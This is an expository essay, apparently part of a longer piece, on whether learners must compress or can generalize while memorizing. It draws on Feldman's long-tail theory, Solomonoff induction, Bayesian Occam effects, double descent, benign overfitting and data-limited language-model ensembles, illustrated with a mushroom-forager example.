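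Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the theory in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), using image classifiers that are now outdated. They trained them on handwritten digits (MNIST) and three collections of photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet). Computing the exact score would mean retraining without each image in turn, so they used an estimate that took less computation. The images with high scores were a mixture of mislabelled pictures, outliers and correctly labelled but unusual ones. When Feldman and Zhang removed the memorized images and trained again, accuracy on new images fell significantly. They then looked for pairs of a memorized training image and a test image where removing the training image made the network much worse on that test image but hardly affected the others. They found many such pairs on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the two images usually looked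 alike.

The pairs are stronger evidence, because the theory predicts this pattern and a general loss of training data would not produce it. They don't show that every memorized label is useful. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorization research, points out that a useful rare example and a mislabelled one can both score high.

Feldman also cites earlier results for differentially private training, which limits how much a model can depend on any one example. Privately trained models reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on a set of house-number images, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models trained without privacy. Private training restricts learning in other ways too, so these gaps are only rough estimates of the accuracy lost by forgetting rare cases.

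*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory, arguing that memorized rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, accepts that memorization is necessary in the settings these theorems cover but finds it unclear how far they apply to typical datasets.

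### A rule plus exceptions

A defender of the original claim can reply that Feldman's learner still abstracts, because it has a general rule for the common cases and a list of exceptions for the rare ones, much like the hypotheses in Board and Pitt's construction. Many learners fit this description, and the two-part code has the same form.

But exceptions are justified only if they improve predictions, and encoding them may take many bits. In the mushroom example with 50,500 subtypes, naming a subtype and its label takes about 17 bits, so the 679 singletons take more than 11,000. At n = 1,000, a list that long has no Occam guarantee, yet it cuts the forager's error by 9 points. The reply is even weaker for the species task of Brown and colleagues, because the list of exceptions would have to hold a constant fraction of the data set.

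The defender has a stronger argument about what an exception does. A memorized mushroom helps only if the forager applies its label to others of the same subtype, which means treating distinguishable mushrooms as the same. Feldman calls this link between an example and the rest of its subtype "coupling" and argues that methods such as predicting from the nearest example have it. So his learner still pools cases, but in very small groups, each based on as little as one example. The model supplies those groups from the start, and a learner can also extend labels by similarity between examples, without storing any categories.

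A good learner therefore doesn't have to compress, even in problems with few examples. For learnable classes of yes/no rules, though, some good learner can base its predictions on a limited number of examples. Scarce data also limit how rich a class of rules a learner can learn. Cai and colleagues give the number of examples needed as about d/ε, where d is the class's VC dimension and ε is the target error. Ignoring constants, 1,000 mushrooms and a target error of 5% allow a VC dimension of roughly 50. The class of odd-number rules on 20 features has a VC dimension of 20, well within that limit.

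## An ideal learner with unlimited memory

Suppose the forager's notebook never fills up, and the forager can remember every rule that might explain the mushrooms, even rules that have predicted badly so far. The forager can then follow Bayes' rule exactly. Each rule h starts with a prior weight of 2^(−L(h)), where L(h) is the rule's description length. After each mushroom, the forager multiplies every rule's weight by the probability the rule gave to that mushroom's label. To judge a new mushroom, the forager averages the predictions of all the rules in proportion to their weights.

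A label with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so multiplying probabilities amounts to adding code lengths. After any number of labels, the weight of a rule is therefore

2^(−L(h)) × 2^(−L(D|h)) = 2^(−total description length).

The forager had three candidates: a plain list that gives every label a probability of one half, a coarse rule using six features, and a fine rule using ten. Their totals were n, 100 + 0.5n and 1,100 + 0.1n bits. At n = 1,000 the weights are 2^(−1,000), 2^(−600) and 2^(−1,200), so the coarse rule outweighs the plain list by a factor of 2^400 and the fine rule by 2^600. The weighted average of the three predictions agrees with the coarse rule's prediction to about 120 decimal places.

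At n = 2,500 the coarse and fine rules have equal weight. If the coarse rule puts the chance that a mushroom is poisonous at 89% and the fine rule puts it at 1.3%, the forager's estimate is 45%. Ten labels earlier the coarse rule outweighs the fine one by 16 to 1, and ten labels later the fine rule outweighs the coarse one by the same ratio. These figures are averages, and in a real sample luck could move the tie by a hundred labels or so.

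So for most of the range between 200 and 2,500 labels, the forager predicts as if it had formed the coarse concept, but it has discarded nothing. The notebook still holds all 20 features of every mushroom, and the fine rule is on the list with a tiny weight. At 10,000 labels, the fine rule outweighs the coarse one by a factor of 2^3,000.

### Every program at once

Someone had to choose the forager's three candidates, but in 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a learner that considers every hypothesis a computer can express. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, present it as a way to combine two old principles. Epicurus advised keeping every theory consistent with the observations, and William of Ockham advised keeping only the simplest. Solomonoff's learner keeps all the consistent theories but gives simpler ones more weight.

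Its hypotheses are sources of endless sequences of 0s and 1s. Each source μ gets the prior weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives a definition that leads to the same weights up to a constant factor. Feed a universal computer a program made of coin tosses, and let M(s) be the probability that its output begins with the sequence s. A 10-bit program that prints s adds 1/1,024 to M(s), and a 20-bit one adds about a millionth. After seeing s, the learner predicts that the next digit is 1 with probability

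M(s1) / (M(s0) + M(s1)).

Even with unlimited memory, no computer can calculate M(s) exactly, because that would require knowing which programs eventually print s. A program that has printed nothing after a billion steps may still print s later. Running more programs for longer brings the estimate closer to the true value, but the learner can never tell how close it is.

In exchange, its errors have a limit. Let ξ_t be the probability that the learner gives to a 1 at step t, and μ_t the probability under the true source. If some program can compute the true source, then

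total expected value of (ξ_t − μ_t)² ≤ K(μ) ln 2 / 2,

apart from a constant that depends on the choice of computer. For a 1,000-bit source the limit is about 347 over the whole endless sequence.

In the proof, the learner assigns every sequence at least 2^(−K(μ)) times its true probability, because the true source is on the list. Its code for the sequence is therefore at most K(μ) bits longer than the ideal code, or K(μ) ln 2 in natural units. On average, this excess equals the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences between the true and predicted probabilities at each step. Each divergence is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities, which gives the factor of one half.

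A predictor that always answers one half has a squared difference of at most 0.25 per digit, so its total takes at least 1,386 digits to reach 347. The bound therefore guarantees little about the first thousand digits. Over a million digits, it limits the average squared difference to 0.00035, a typical gap of about 1.9 percentage points, but it doesn't determine when the bad predictions occur.

If the sequence follows a deterministic rule, the probabilities that Solomonoff's learner gives to wrong digits add up to at most K(μ) ln 2, or 693 for a 1,000-bit rule. For a noisy source, Hutter compares the learner with a predictor that knows the source, when each guesses 0 or 1 at random according to its own probabilities. If the source takes 1,000 bits to describe and that predictor is expected to make 100,000 errors in a million digits, the learner is expected to make at most about 12,500 more.

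The argument holds for any weighted average that includes the true source. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives ln(1/w) as the limit on the summed divergences, where w is the prior weight of the true source. If the forager's fine rule is the true one, its length of 1,100 bits limits the total squared error to about 381. These limits depend on the length of the true rule, and even a short rule can use every feature.

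*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) lists two well-known problems with the method, incomputability and dependence on the choice of computer. The usual reply to the second is that learners with different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate. That helps little with only 1,000 mushrooms, where the choice of language determined whether the Occam bound guaranteed anything.

### Why averaging favours small families

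Weights of 2^(−L(h)) favour short rules by design. A Bayesian learner can also favour simple families of rules even when it gives the families equal prior weight. In *A note on the evidence and Bayesian Occam's razor*, Murray and Ghahramani (2005) trace the standard picture of this Bayesian Occam effect to David MacKay's 1991 thesis.

Chicago Booth's *Why AI Models Work When Theory Suggests They Shouldn't*, an article on work by Nicholas Polson and Vadim Sokolov, illustrates this with the numbers −1, 3, 7, 11. An arithmetic sequence fits them with two parameters, and a cubic equation fits them with four. If every parameter can be any whole number from −10 to 10, there are 441 arithmetic sequences and 194,481 cubics. Exactly one member of each family produces the data, and the matching cubic has zeros for its last two coefficients. A randomly chosen arithmetic sequence therefore produces the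 data with probability 1/441, and a randomly chosen cubic with probability 1/194,481. A learner that gave the two families equal weight at the start now favours the arithmetic sequences by 441 to 1, although both families fit the data perfectly.

Statisticians call this probability the evidence for a family. It is low for a family too rigid to generate data like those observed, and for one so flexible that it spreads its probability over many possible datasets. MDL penalizes both kinds of family too.

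### Large models and small samples

In *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1996), Radford Neal argued that a Bayesian learner doesn't have to choose a simpler network just because it has fewer examples, even though the Occam effect seems to favor small models when examples are few. He gave the networks' parameters priors under which the functions the networks compute settle into sensible forms as the networks become infinitely large. Large networks with these priors did well on small data sets.

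Carl Rasmussen and Zoubin Ghahramani set out to reconcile the two views in a 2001 paper, also titled *Occam's Razor* like the one by Blumer and colleagues. They built curves by adding waves of increasing frequency, so that a model of order D uses the first D frequencies and has 2D + 1 adjustable weights. The data were 24 noisy points from a function that jumps from −1 to 1, and no model of finite order can reproduce that jump exactly.

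When the prior allowed every frequency the same strength, the evidence peaked at an order of about 6. This peak was a consequence of the prior, not a limit on the complexity that 24 points could support. With equal strengths, each added frequency makes a typical curve under the prior more jagged. Rasmussen and Ghahramani then made the prior variance of each wave's strength inversely proportional to the cube of its frequency. The evidence stayed flat once the model was complex enough, and the predictions hardly changed as the order rose. They were also more sensible than those of the order-6 model with equal strengths, which confidently predicted a dip in a gap between the data points.

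Next, Rasmussen and Ghahramani fixed the order at 200, which gives 401 weights for 24 data points, and varied how fast the prior shrank the high frequencies. The evidence was highest when the shrinkage grew with the cube of the frequency. They conclude that Occam's razor always applies, but to the complexity of the functions a learner expects and not necessarily to the number of parameters.

In the earlier example, the learner with 6,000 bins for 6,000 noisy examples did badly because it treated every bin as unrelated to its neighbours. With a prior that expects neighbouring bins to have similar values, it could keep all 6,000 and estimate each bin's value from nearby examples too, so the fine bins would not hurt its predictions.

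If the learner's prior matches how often different problems actually occur, no method that uses fewer records will predict better on average, because the learner could have ignored the extra records itself if that had helped. Discarding records can improve predictions when the prior is wrong, but the learner could instead correct the prior and keep the records, as Rasmussen and Ghahramani did with the wave strengths.

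### Predicting from stored cases

Neal showed that some of his infinitely large networks become Gaussian processes, which make predictions without any adjustable weights. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions under which the outputs at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. The learner specifies a covariance for every pair of inputs, which states how closely it expects their outcomes to move together. If the average outcome is zero, its prediction for a new case is

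kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y.

Here y lists the stored outcomes, k lists the covariances between the new case and the stored ones, K holds the covariances among the stored cases, σ² is the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose the forager records each mushroom's toxin level as its difference from the average, and that the prior variance and the noise variance are both 1. One stored mushroom measured 2, and its toxin level has a covariance of 0.8 with the new mushroom's. The prediction is 0.8/(1 + 1) × 2 = 0.8. With 16 identical-looking stored mushrooms that average 2, each with that same covariance, the prediction rises to 0.8 × 16/17 × 2, or about 1.5. The learner pools its examples, giving 16 of them more weight than one, but it has no categories. A slightly different new mushroom would get a slightly different prediction.

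Exemplar models do something similar for yes/no answers. The learner stores every labelled case and, for each label, adds up the new case's similarity to the stored cases with that label. Suppose each feature on which two mushrooms differ halves their similarity. A new mushroom differs from one stored poisonous mushroom on one feature and from another on two. It differs from three stored safe mushrooms on three, three and four features. The similarities add up to 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 for poisonous and 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.0625 = 0.3125 for safe, so the estimated chance that the new mushroom is poisonous is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.3125), or about 71%.

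The similarity measure replaces the choice of categories, and a bad measure can do as much harm as bad categories. Suppose the forager has stored 1,000 mushrooms, each with 20 features set by coin tosses, and similarity to a new mushroom halves with each difference. The total similarity is then about 3.2, and about two thirds of it comes from mushrooms that differ from the new one on five to eight features. If only six features matter, the typical mushroom in this similarity-weighted vote matches the new one on just four of them.

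Suppose the forager adjusts the measure so that a difference on any of the six relevant features reduces the similarity to zero, while differences on the other 14 have no effect. The model then predicts the share of poisonous mushrooms among those with the same values for those six features. These are the same predictions as the 64 groups give, but the forager computes them from the full notebook and can change the measure when more data come in. Neal also found that Bayesian learning could learn from the data which inputs were relevant, so a person doesn't always have to make this adjustment by hand.

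Rathmanner and Hutter make the general case for doing without concepts. They write that only the predictions matter for making good decisions, not the models.

### A prior that suits the experiment

*Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model*, a 2018 paper by Henry Mattingly, Mark Transtrum, Michael Abbott and Benjamin Machta, makes the strongest opposing argument because it derives simplicity from limited data without limiting memory. They ask which prior would let an experimenter learn the most from a planned experiment, where the plan includes how much data to collect.

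Let θ stand for the unknown parameters and x for the data that the experiment will produce. The authors choose the prior p(θ) that maximizes the mutual information

I(X; Θ) = H(X) − H(X | Θ).

H(X) is the learner's uncertainty about the data in bits, and H(X | Θ) is the average uncertainty that would remain if it knew the parameters. The learner learns most from data that it can't predict beforehand but could have predicted if it had known θ.

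Suppose the experiment is one toss of a coin, and θ is the coin's probability of heads. If the prior spreads θ evenly from 0 to 1, the toss gives 0.28 bits of information about θ on average. The prior that maximizes this information gives half its weight to "always heads" and half to "always tails", and the toss then gives a full bit. Each percentage point of weight on a fair coin reduces this by 0.01 bits, because knowing that a coin is fair doesn't help predict its toss. So for one toss, the best prior includes only two coins instead of a continuous range.

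For two tosses, the same calculation gives a weight of 2/17, about 12%, to a fair coin and about 44% to each of the extremes. As the number of tosses grows, more coins receive weight, and the weights approach a smooth distribution called Jeffreys prior. The forager's estimate of (m₁ + ½)/(m + 1) comes from the Jeffreys prior for a coin.

Mattingly and colleagues apply the method to a mixture of two radioactive substances in equal amounts, where the experimenter measures the total activity at two times to estimate the two decay rates. When the measurements are very noisy, the best prior contains only two possibilities, that neither substance decays or that both decay immediately. As the noise falls, the prior first adds points where the two rates are equal, which treats the substances as one, and later adds points where the rates differ. Going from one useful parameter to two takes about 50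 times as many repetitions, which they compare to the difference between a week's data and a year's. The single shared rate is close to a coarse concept that depends only on the amount of data.

The paper mainly criticizes Jeffreys prior, which can let details that the experiment can't detect dominate what the learner expects. In one example, a single parameter between 0 and 1 has a visible effect. If the model also includes ten parameters with almost no effect, Jeffreys prior can put over 99.9% of its weight on the upper half of the visible parameter's range. A similar problem arose with Rasmussen and Ghahramani's waves, where the high frequencies determined what a typical curve looked like when all frequencies had equal strength. Mattingly and colleagues drop the parameters until there are enough data to measure them. Rasmussen and Ghahramani kept all the high frequencies but shrank their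 influence, which shows that a learner can avoid the problem without a simpler theory.

The prior of Mattingly and colleagues also changes with the sample size, which is a serious objection to using it as a model of a learner that keeps seeing new cases. Suppose two people use this prior, and each tosses the same coin once and gets heads. The one who planned a single toss is now certain that the coin always lands heads. The one who planned two tosses gives that a probability of 15/17, or 88%, and still allows for a fair coin. They disagree only because they planned different numbers of tosses. If the first person then tosses again and gets tails, Bayes' rule gives no answer, because the one-toss prior allows only coins that always land heads or always land tails, and the two results have ruled out both.

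The paper acknowledges that a second experiment may require a new prior, which means changing beliefs in a way Bayes' theorem doesn't describe. It treats the limit on data as part of the experiment's definition, so extra repetitions make it a different experiment. It also accepts that the chosen points will very likely exclude the true parameter value, because a useful theory deliberately ignores microscopic effects known to exist. That is a reasonable defence for a physicist choosing a theory for a given instrument. But the prior is chosen to learn as much as possible about the parameters, and a learner that wants to predict the next case has a different goal. After one head, the forager's formula gives a 75% chance of heads on the next toss, while the one-toss prior gives 100%.

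### A prior, coarse predictions and a stored category

The ideal learner needs a prior that favours some hypotheses over others. If the forager gave equal weight to every possible table of answers, then by the no-free-lunch count the average prediction for an unseen mushroom would stay at one half, however large the notebook was. But the prior could favour the odd-number rule, which uses all 20 features, just as well as it could favour a coarse rule.

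Whether the learner's predictions should be coarse depends on the prior and the sample size. In the three-rule example, they are approximately coarse for most of the range from 200 to 2,500 labels, but never exactly, because the fine rule always keeps some weight. Two mushrooms that match on the six features and differ on the other four can therefore get different predictions. The difference is far too small to notice at 1,000 labels but can reach 49 percentage points at 2,500. With a Gaussian process, the predictions can vary smoothly between cases at every sample size.

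The learner never needs to replace its records with a coarse category. At n = 1,000 it puts nearly all its weight on the coarse rule, and nobody could distinguish its predictions from those of a learner that had stored only the category. One could therefore argue that it has the concept in every way that matters. But only a learner that keeps all its records can switch to the fine rule as soon as the data support it.

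A learner that uses explicit categories need not fix their number in advance. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) describe infinite mixture models, Bayesian models that sort cases into classes and add classes as the data indicate. In a common version, the nth case starts a new class with prior probability 1/n. Before the learner looks at any features, the expected number of classes is about 7.5 for 1,000 cases and 14.4 for a million.

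The strongest practical reason for settling on one rule is the computation needed to average over all of them. There are 38,760 ways to choose six features out of 20 and 2^64 ways to label the combinations of their values, so the forager would have to keep track of about 7 × 10^23 coarse rules alone. Rasmussen and Ghahramani say that a learner should average over all its models, but may select one as an approximation when the evidence is strongly peaked or for practical reasons. At n = 1,000, a forager who kept only the coarse rule would predict the next mushroom just as well as the ideal learner. By n = 10,000, without the fine rule, it would have needed about 3,000 more bits than the ideal learner to encode the same labels.

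## Adding capacity while the data stay fixed

The ideal learner averages over all its rules, so adding one more complicated rule with a tiny prior weight hardly changes its predictions. Training a neural network normally ends with a single setting of the parameters, and a larger network has more bad settings where training could end. Enlarging a network while its data stay fixed therefore helps distinguish the two explanations of abstraction. If a network generalizes only because it lacks the room to memorize its examples, enlarging it should make it stop generalizing.

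### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much standard networks can memorize. They gave random labels to the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Storing those labels takes about 166,000 bits, and no rule can compress them. The networks fitted them almost perfectly, with the same training settings as for the real labels and only a little more training time. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels.

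Networks trained on random labels classified about 10% of new images correctly, the same as guessing. The same architectures did much better when trained on the real labels, even without any explicit regularization.

| Network | Parameters | Random labels fitted | Real labels fitted | New images right (real labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 100% | 85.8% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 99.8% | 100% | 76.1% |
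| Fully connected, three layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 100% | 52.4% |

All three networks could memorize the whole training set, and all three fitted it. Yet Inception got 86% of new images right and the fully connected network 52%, so the difference must come from inductive bias. The two better networks apply the same small detectors at every position in an image, while the fully connected network has to learn each position separately. Regularization mattered less. Weight decay and random cropping raised Inception's score from 85.8% to 89.1%, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularization is neither necessary for good generalization nor enough to ensure it.

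They also proved that a simple network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels for n examples with d features. It uses d parameters to turn each example into a single number, n to place a threshold next to each number, and n to set how much the output changes at each threshold. For the forager's 1,000 mushrooms with 20 features, 2,020 parameters are enough, provided no two mushrooms have the same description.

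These results rule out the simplest classical explanation, that training can reach only a small class of rules. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) add an argument about noise. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, even the best rule disagrees with 10% of new labels. A network that fits every training label then has a gap of at least 10 percentage points between its training error and its true error, however many examples it has seen. So no bound on that gap can shrink to zero, even if the network predicts as well as possible.

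*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that networks memorizing random labels still learn properties of the images, which sometimes helps and sometimes hurts when they are later trained on other images.

### The interpolation threshold

A model reaches the interpolation threshold when it is just large enough to fit every training example. In linear regression, this happens when the number of parameters equals the number of examples. For classifiers, *Understanding the double descent curve in Machine Learning* (2022) puts the threshold at the number of examples times the number of classes, which is 500,000 for CIFAR-10. The networks in the table have about three times that many parameters.

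Mikhail Belkin and colleagues compared models on both sides of this threshold in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). As models grow, error on new cases first falls and then rises, as the bias-variance tradeoff predicts, and it peaks near the threshold. Beyond the threshold it falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. They named this curve double descent. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the effect back about three decades, to work by Manfred Opper.

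In 2019 Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found the same curve in modern deep networks. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes one of their experiments, which trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the training labels deliberately wrong. The researchers found a second descent as the network grew, and also as a network of fixed size trained for longer. The peak was most prominent with wrong labels and smaller when they stopped training early, according to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021).

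*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally doesn't appear when researchers scale up language models, and that the number of parameters may be a poor measure of a network's complexity. For linear regression, however, the whole double descent curve can be calculated.

### A regression with more parameters than examples

*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) studies a learner that predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of p features. The true outcome is also such a sum, plus noise of variance σ². In the simplest case, the features are independent, each with variance 1, and the squares of the true weights add up to r². The learner sees n examples, so it has γ = p/n parameters per example.

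Below γ = 1 the learner uses ordinary least squares. Above it, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and the learner takes the one with the smallest sum of squares, which is the minimum-norm solution. Gradient descent ends there by itself if it starts with all weights at zero. As n and p grow, the excess error (the average squared distance from the true noise-free outcome on new cases) approaches

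σ² γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1,

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

Above the threshold, the first term is squared bias and the second is variance. With r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, a learner that always predicts zero has an excess error of 1. The table gives results for 1,000 examples. Its last column shows ridge regression, the linear counterpart of weight decay, which penalizes large weights. The penalty is set to the strength that gives the lowest error.

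| Parameters | γ | Squared bias | Variance | Excess error | With the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 900 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.35 |
| 1,100 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 | 0.43 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Near the threshold the learner has barely enough parameters to fit the examples, so it needs large weights to match their noise. At γ = 1.1 the squares of its weights add up to about 3.4, compared with 1 for the true weights. With more parameters, it can fit the same noise using smaller weights. Suppose an example has an outcome of 2. With a single feature of value 1, the weight must be 2, and its square is 4. With four such features, each weight can be 0.5, and the squares add up to 1. At γ = 10 the squares of the learner's weights add up to 0.13, and the noise does little harm.

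The bias grows because a thousand examples span at most a thousand directions in the space of features, and the minimum-norm solution puts no weight on any other. With 10,000 features, that solution captures only a tenth of the signal and does little better than always predicting zero. Extra parameters remove the peak, but the lowest error above the threshold, 0.75 at γ = 2, is three times that of the small model. Each row is also a different problem, because the true outcome depends on all p features and p changes between rows.

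Holding the number of parameters fixed gives a cleaner comparison. With 1,000 parameters, going from 500 examples (γ = 2) to 909 (γ = 1.1) raises the excess error from 0.75 to 2.59. Nakkiran analysed this effect in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019). With the best penalty, the same extra examples lower the error from 0.64 to 0.43. That penalized learner makes the same predictions as a Bayesian learner whose normal prior on the weights has the right width, so extra examples never raise its expected error. The peak occurs because the unpenalized learner fits the noise exactly, with too few examples to average it out and too few spare parameters to dilute it.

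### When the larger model wins

Extra parameters can help when the small model is missing relevant features. Suppose the true outcome depends on many features but the learner sees only p of them, and these carry a share 1 − 1/(1 + γ) of the signal. With the same r² and σ², no model below the threshold beats always predicting zero. Above the threshold, the error reaches a minimum of about 0.94 at γ = 6, so the larger model now does better, though only slightly.

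The gain is much bigger if the features are many noisy measurements of a few hidden causes. A mushroom's age and the dampness of the soil, for example, might each affect hundreds of measurable traits. In Hastie and colleagues' model, d hidden factors determine the outcome, and each feature is a mixture of those factors plus an equal amount of its own noise. With 20 factors, 400 examples and no noise in the outcome, their formulas give the following errors, as shares of the outcome's variance.

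| Features | Error on new cases |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 |
| 190 | 0.18 |
| 440 | 0.48 |
| 800 | 0.05 |
| 4,000 | 0.008 |

The model with 4,000 features has less than a twentieth of the error of the 190-feature model, which is the best one below the threshold. Each new feature is another measurement of the same 20 factors, so the noise in single features averages out. The large model pools features much as a broad bin pools examples. It makes almost the same prediction for two mushrooms that differ only in the noise of a few traits, although it stores 4,000 weights and discards none. This effect is close to abstraction, and it required more parameters.

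In this model, Hastie and colleagues found that the best ridge penalty at high γ is zero, so adding a further preference for simplicity does not improve the minimum-norm fit. In the model with independent features, a tuned penalty did better than the minimum-norm fit at every γ. Whether exact fitting is good enough depends on how the signal is distributed in the data, which the learner cannot choose.

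### Fitting the noise without harm

A linear model can fit even noisy outcomes exactly with almost no loss of predictive accuracy. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett et al., 2019) gives conditions for this based on effective rank, the total variance of a set of features divided by the largest variance among them. The effective rank must be small compared with n for all the features together, but large compared with n for the weak features that remain after setting aside the few strongest.

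Suppose a learner with 1,000 examples has ten strong features of variance 1 and a million weak ones of variance 0.00001 that are unrelated to the outcome. Each group has a total variance of 10. The effective rank of the whole set is 20/1 = 20, and that of the weak features alone is 10/0.00001, or a million, so both conditions hold.

The minimum-norm solution then uses the strong features to fit what the examples have in common, shrinking those features' weights by about 1%, and uses the weak features to fit whatever is left over in each example. The weak features' values form a pattern unique to each example. A pattern's overlap with itself is about 10, while its overlap with a new case's pattern is typically about 0.01, so the new case picks up only about a thousandth of the correction for any one example. Memorizing the noise in all 1,000 examples adds about 0.1% of the noise variance to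 the error, and estimating the ten strong weights adds another 1%.

With 2,000 weak features instead of a million, the memorized noise would add an error about as large as the noise variance. Benign overfitting therefore needs far more parameters than examples, and the variances must meet tight restrictions. Bartlett and colleagues later described such solutions as a simple component that is useful for prediction plus a "spiky" one that lets the model fit the data. This resembles the forager's coarse rule with its list of exceptions, except that here the learner stores the list in its weights. The list takes up most of the model but doesn't improve prediction, so the learner doesn't need the capacity to store it. Ordinary least squares with ten weights would predict just as well if it were given the ten features that matter.

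### Small weights as a kind of simplicity

Many researchers explain these results by saying that training picks the simplest solution that fits the data. Belkin described this as choosing the smoothest function that fits the data perfectly, and called it a very pure form of Occam's razor. On this account, larger models do better because a larger space of functions contains smoother ones that fit.

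Sterkenburg and colleagues object that "simplest" has changed its meaning. The classical theorems link generalization to the VC dimension of a whole class of rules, whereas low norm and smoothness are properties of single models. The authors know of no theorem that links these properties to generalization without an assumption about the problem. They consider compression-based bounds for networks as a possible exception, but reply that these are tight only when a model that fits the data also has a short description under a prior chosen beforehand.

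A change of units illustrates the objection. Suppose the forager has measured one mushroom, with a cap 10 centimetres wide, a stem 10 centimetres long and a toxin level of 20. The minimum-norm solution gives both features a weight of 1, so it predicts a toxin level of 30 for a mushroom with the same cap and a 20-centimetre stem. If the forager records only the cap in millimetres, its value becomes 100, and the minimum-norm solution attributes nearly all the toxin to the cap. The prediction for the second mushroom is now 20.2, although the mushrooms and the learner's capacity are the same.

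A preference for small weights is an inductive bias like any other, and it helps when the features are on a scale that suits the problem. They were in the case with hidden factors, but not when the signal was spread evenly across 10,000 independent features.

### Language models on a fixed amount of text

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how added capacity should be used when the data are fixed. They limited the training data to 200 million tokens of web text (a token is a word or part of a word) and allowed unlimited computation. The usual rule for language models, known as Chinchilla scaling, is 20 tokens per parameter, which would give a model with 10 million parameters. Their models had from 150 million to 1.4 billion.

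Loss here is the average code length per token of new text under the model's predictions, measured with natural logarithms instead of base 2. With the standard recipe, both repeating the text and enlarging the model eventually raised the loss. A model of 300 million parameters overfitted after too many passes through the text. A model of 1.4 billion did worse than one of 600 million, even with the number of passes and the learning rate chosen separately for each size.

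The remedy was much stronger regularization. Language models usually train with a weight decay of 0.1. The best value here was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2, about 30 times the usual, for the two largest. With these settings, loss fell steadily as models grew, along the curve

loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The constant 3.43 estimates the loss of a single model of unlimited size.

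Kim and colleagues then trained several 300-million-parameter models that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the training text, and averaged their outputs. An ensemble of three did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Using larger models and more of them improved the results further.

| Recipe, 200 million tokens | Loss | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
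| Best standard recipe | 3.75 | 5.41 |
| One regularized model, unlimited size | 3.43 | 4.95 |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 | 4.82 |
| Unlimited number and size | 3.17 | 4.57 |

Only the first row is a loss that an actual model reached. The other rows are limits of fitted curves, and the last is the limit of a curve fitted to other such limits. For the single regularized models, the estimated limits varied by at most 0.02 across three repetitions, which is small compared with the differences in the table.

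The researchers estimated how much text the standard recipe would need to reach the same losses. To reach 3.17, it would need 5.17 times as much, or just over a billion tokens. It would need 3.75 times as much to match the best ensemble they actually trained, which had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, and 2.09 times as much to match the best single model. The estimates for trained models are more reliable, though they also rely on a curve fitted to the standard recipe at four amounts of text. The gains carried over to three sets of questions about science and everyday physics, on which the best ensemble beat the best unregularized model by 9% on average.

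Large ensembles did better when their members were trained with more passes through the text and less weight decay than the best single models, which made each member overfit more. These settings lowered the estimated limit for ensembles of 300-million-parameter models from 3.34 to 3.27. Averaging removes much of the noise that each member has memorized, because the members make different errors, so it can replace some of the regularization.

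### A population of models

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) took averaging further, with 1.8 billion parameters and only 100 million tokens. They cite Solomonoff's ideal learner as the reason for keeping many models instead of refining one.

The method reduces the computation needed to collect the models. It raises and lowers the learning rate in cycles of two passes through the text and saves a copy of the model at the end of each cycle. In the main experiment, two training runs of 64 cycles produced 128 copies in total. After the first few cycles, each model learns partly from the text and partly from the predictions of the copy before it. Finally, the method fits a weight for each copy on text that none of them trained on.

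q0 was compared with a strong alternative, an ensemble that averaged eight separately trained models. With 256 total passes through the text, the ensemble reached a loss of 3.048 and q0 reached 3.003. With 960 passes, q0 reached 2.987. These losses aren't comparable to those of Kim and colleagues, because the models were trained on different text. The final result was equivalent to training the baseline of a public challenge called Slowrun on about 12.9 times as much data. The ordinary ensemble was already equivalent to about 10 times as much, so most of the gain came from heavy regularization and plain averaging.

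The link to Solomonoff is loose. His learner gives more weight to hypotheses with short descriptions, whereas q0 gives more weight to copies that improve the joint prediction, including some that predict rather badly on their own. Mandal and colleagues present their weights as a practical substitute for an uncomputable complexity prior. Their results are evidence that averaging helps when data are scarce, but don't show whether simplicity is the right basis for the weights.

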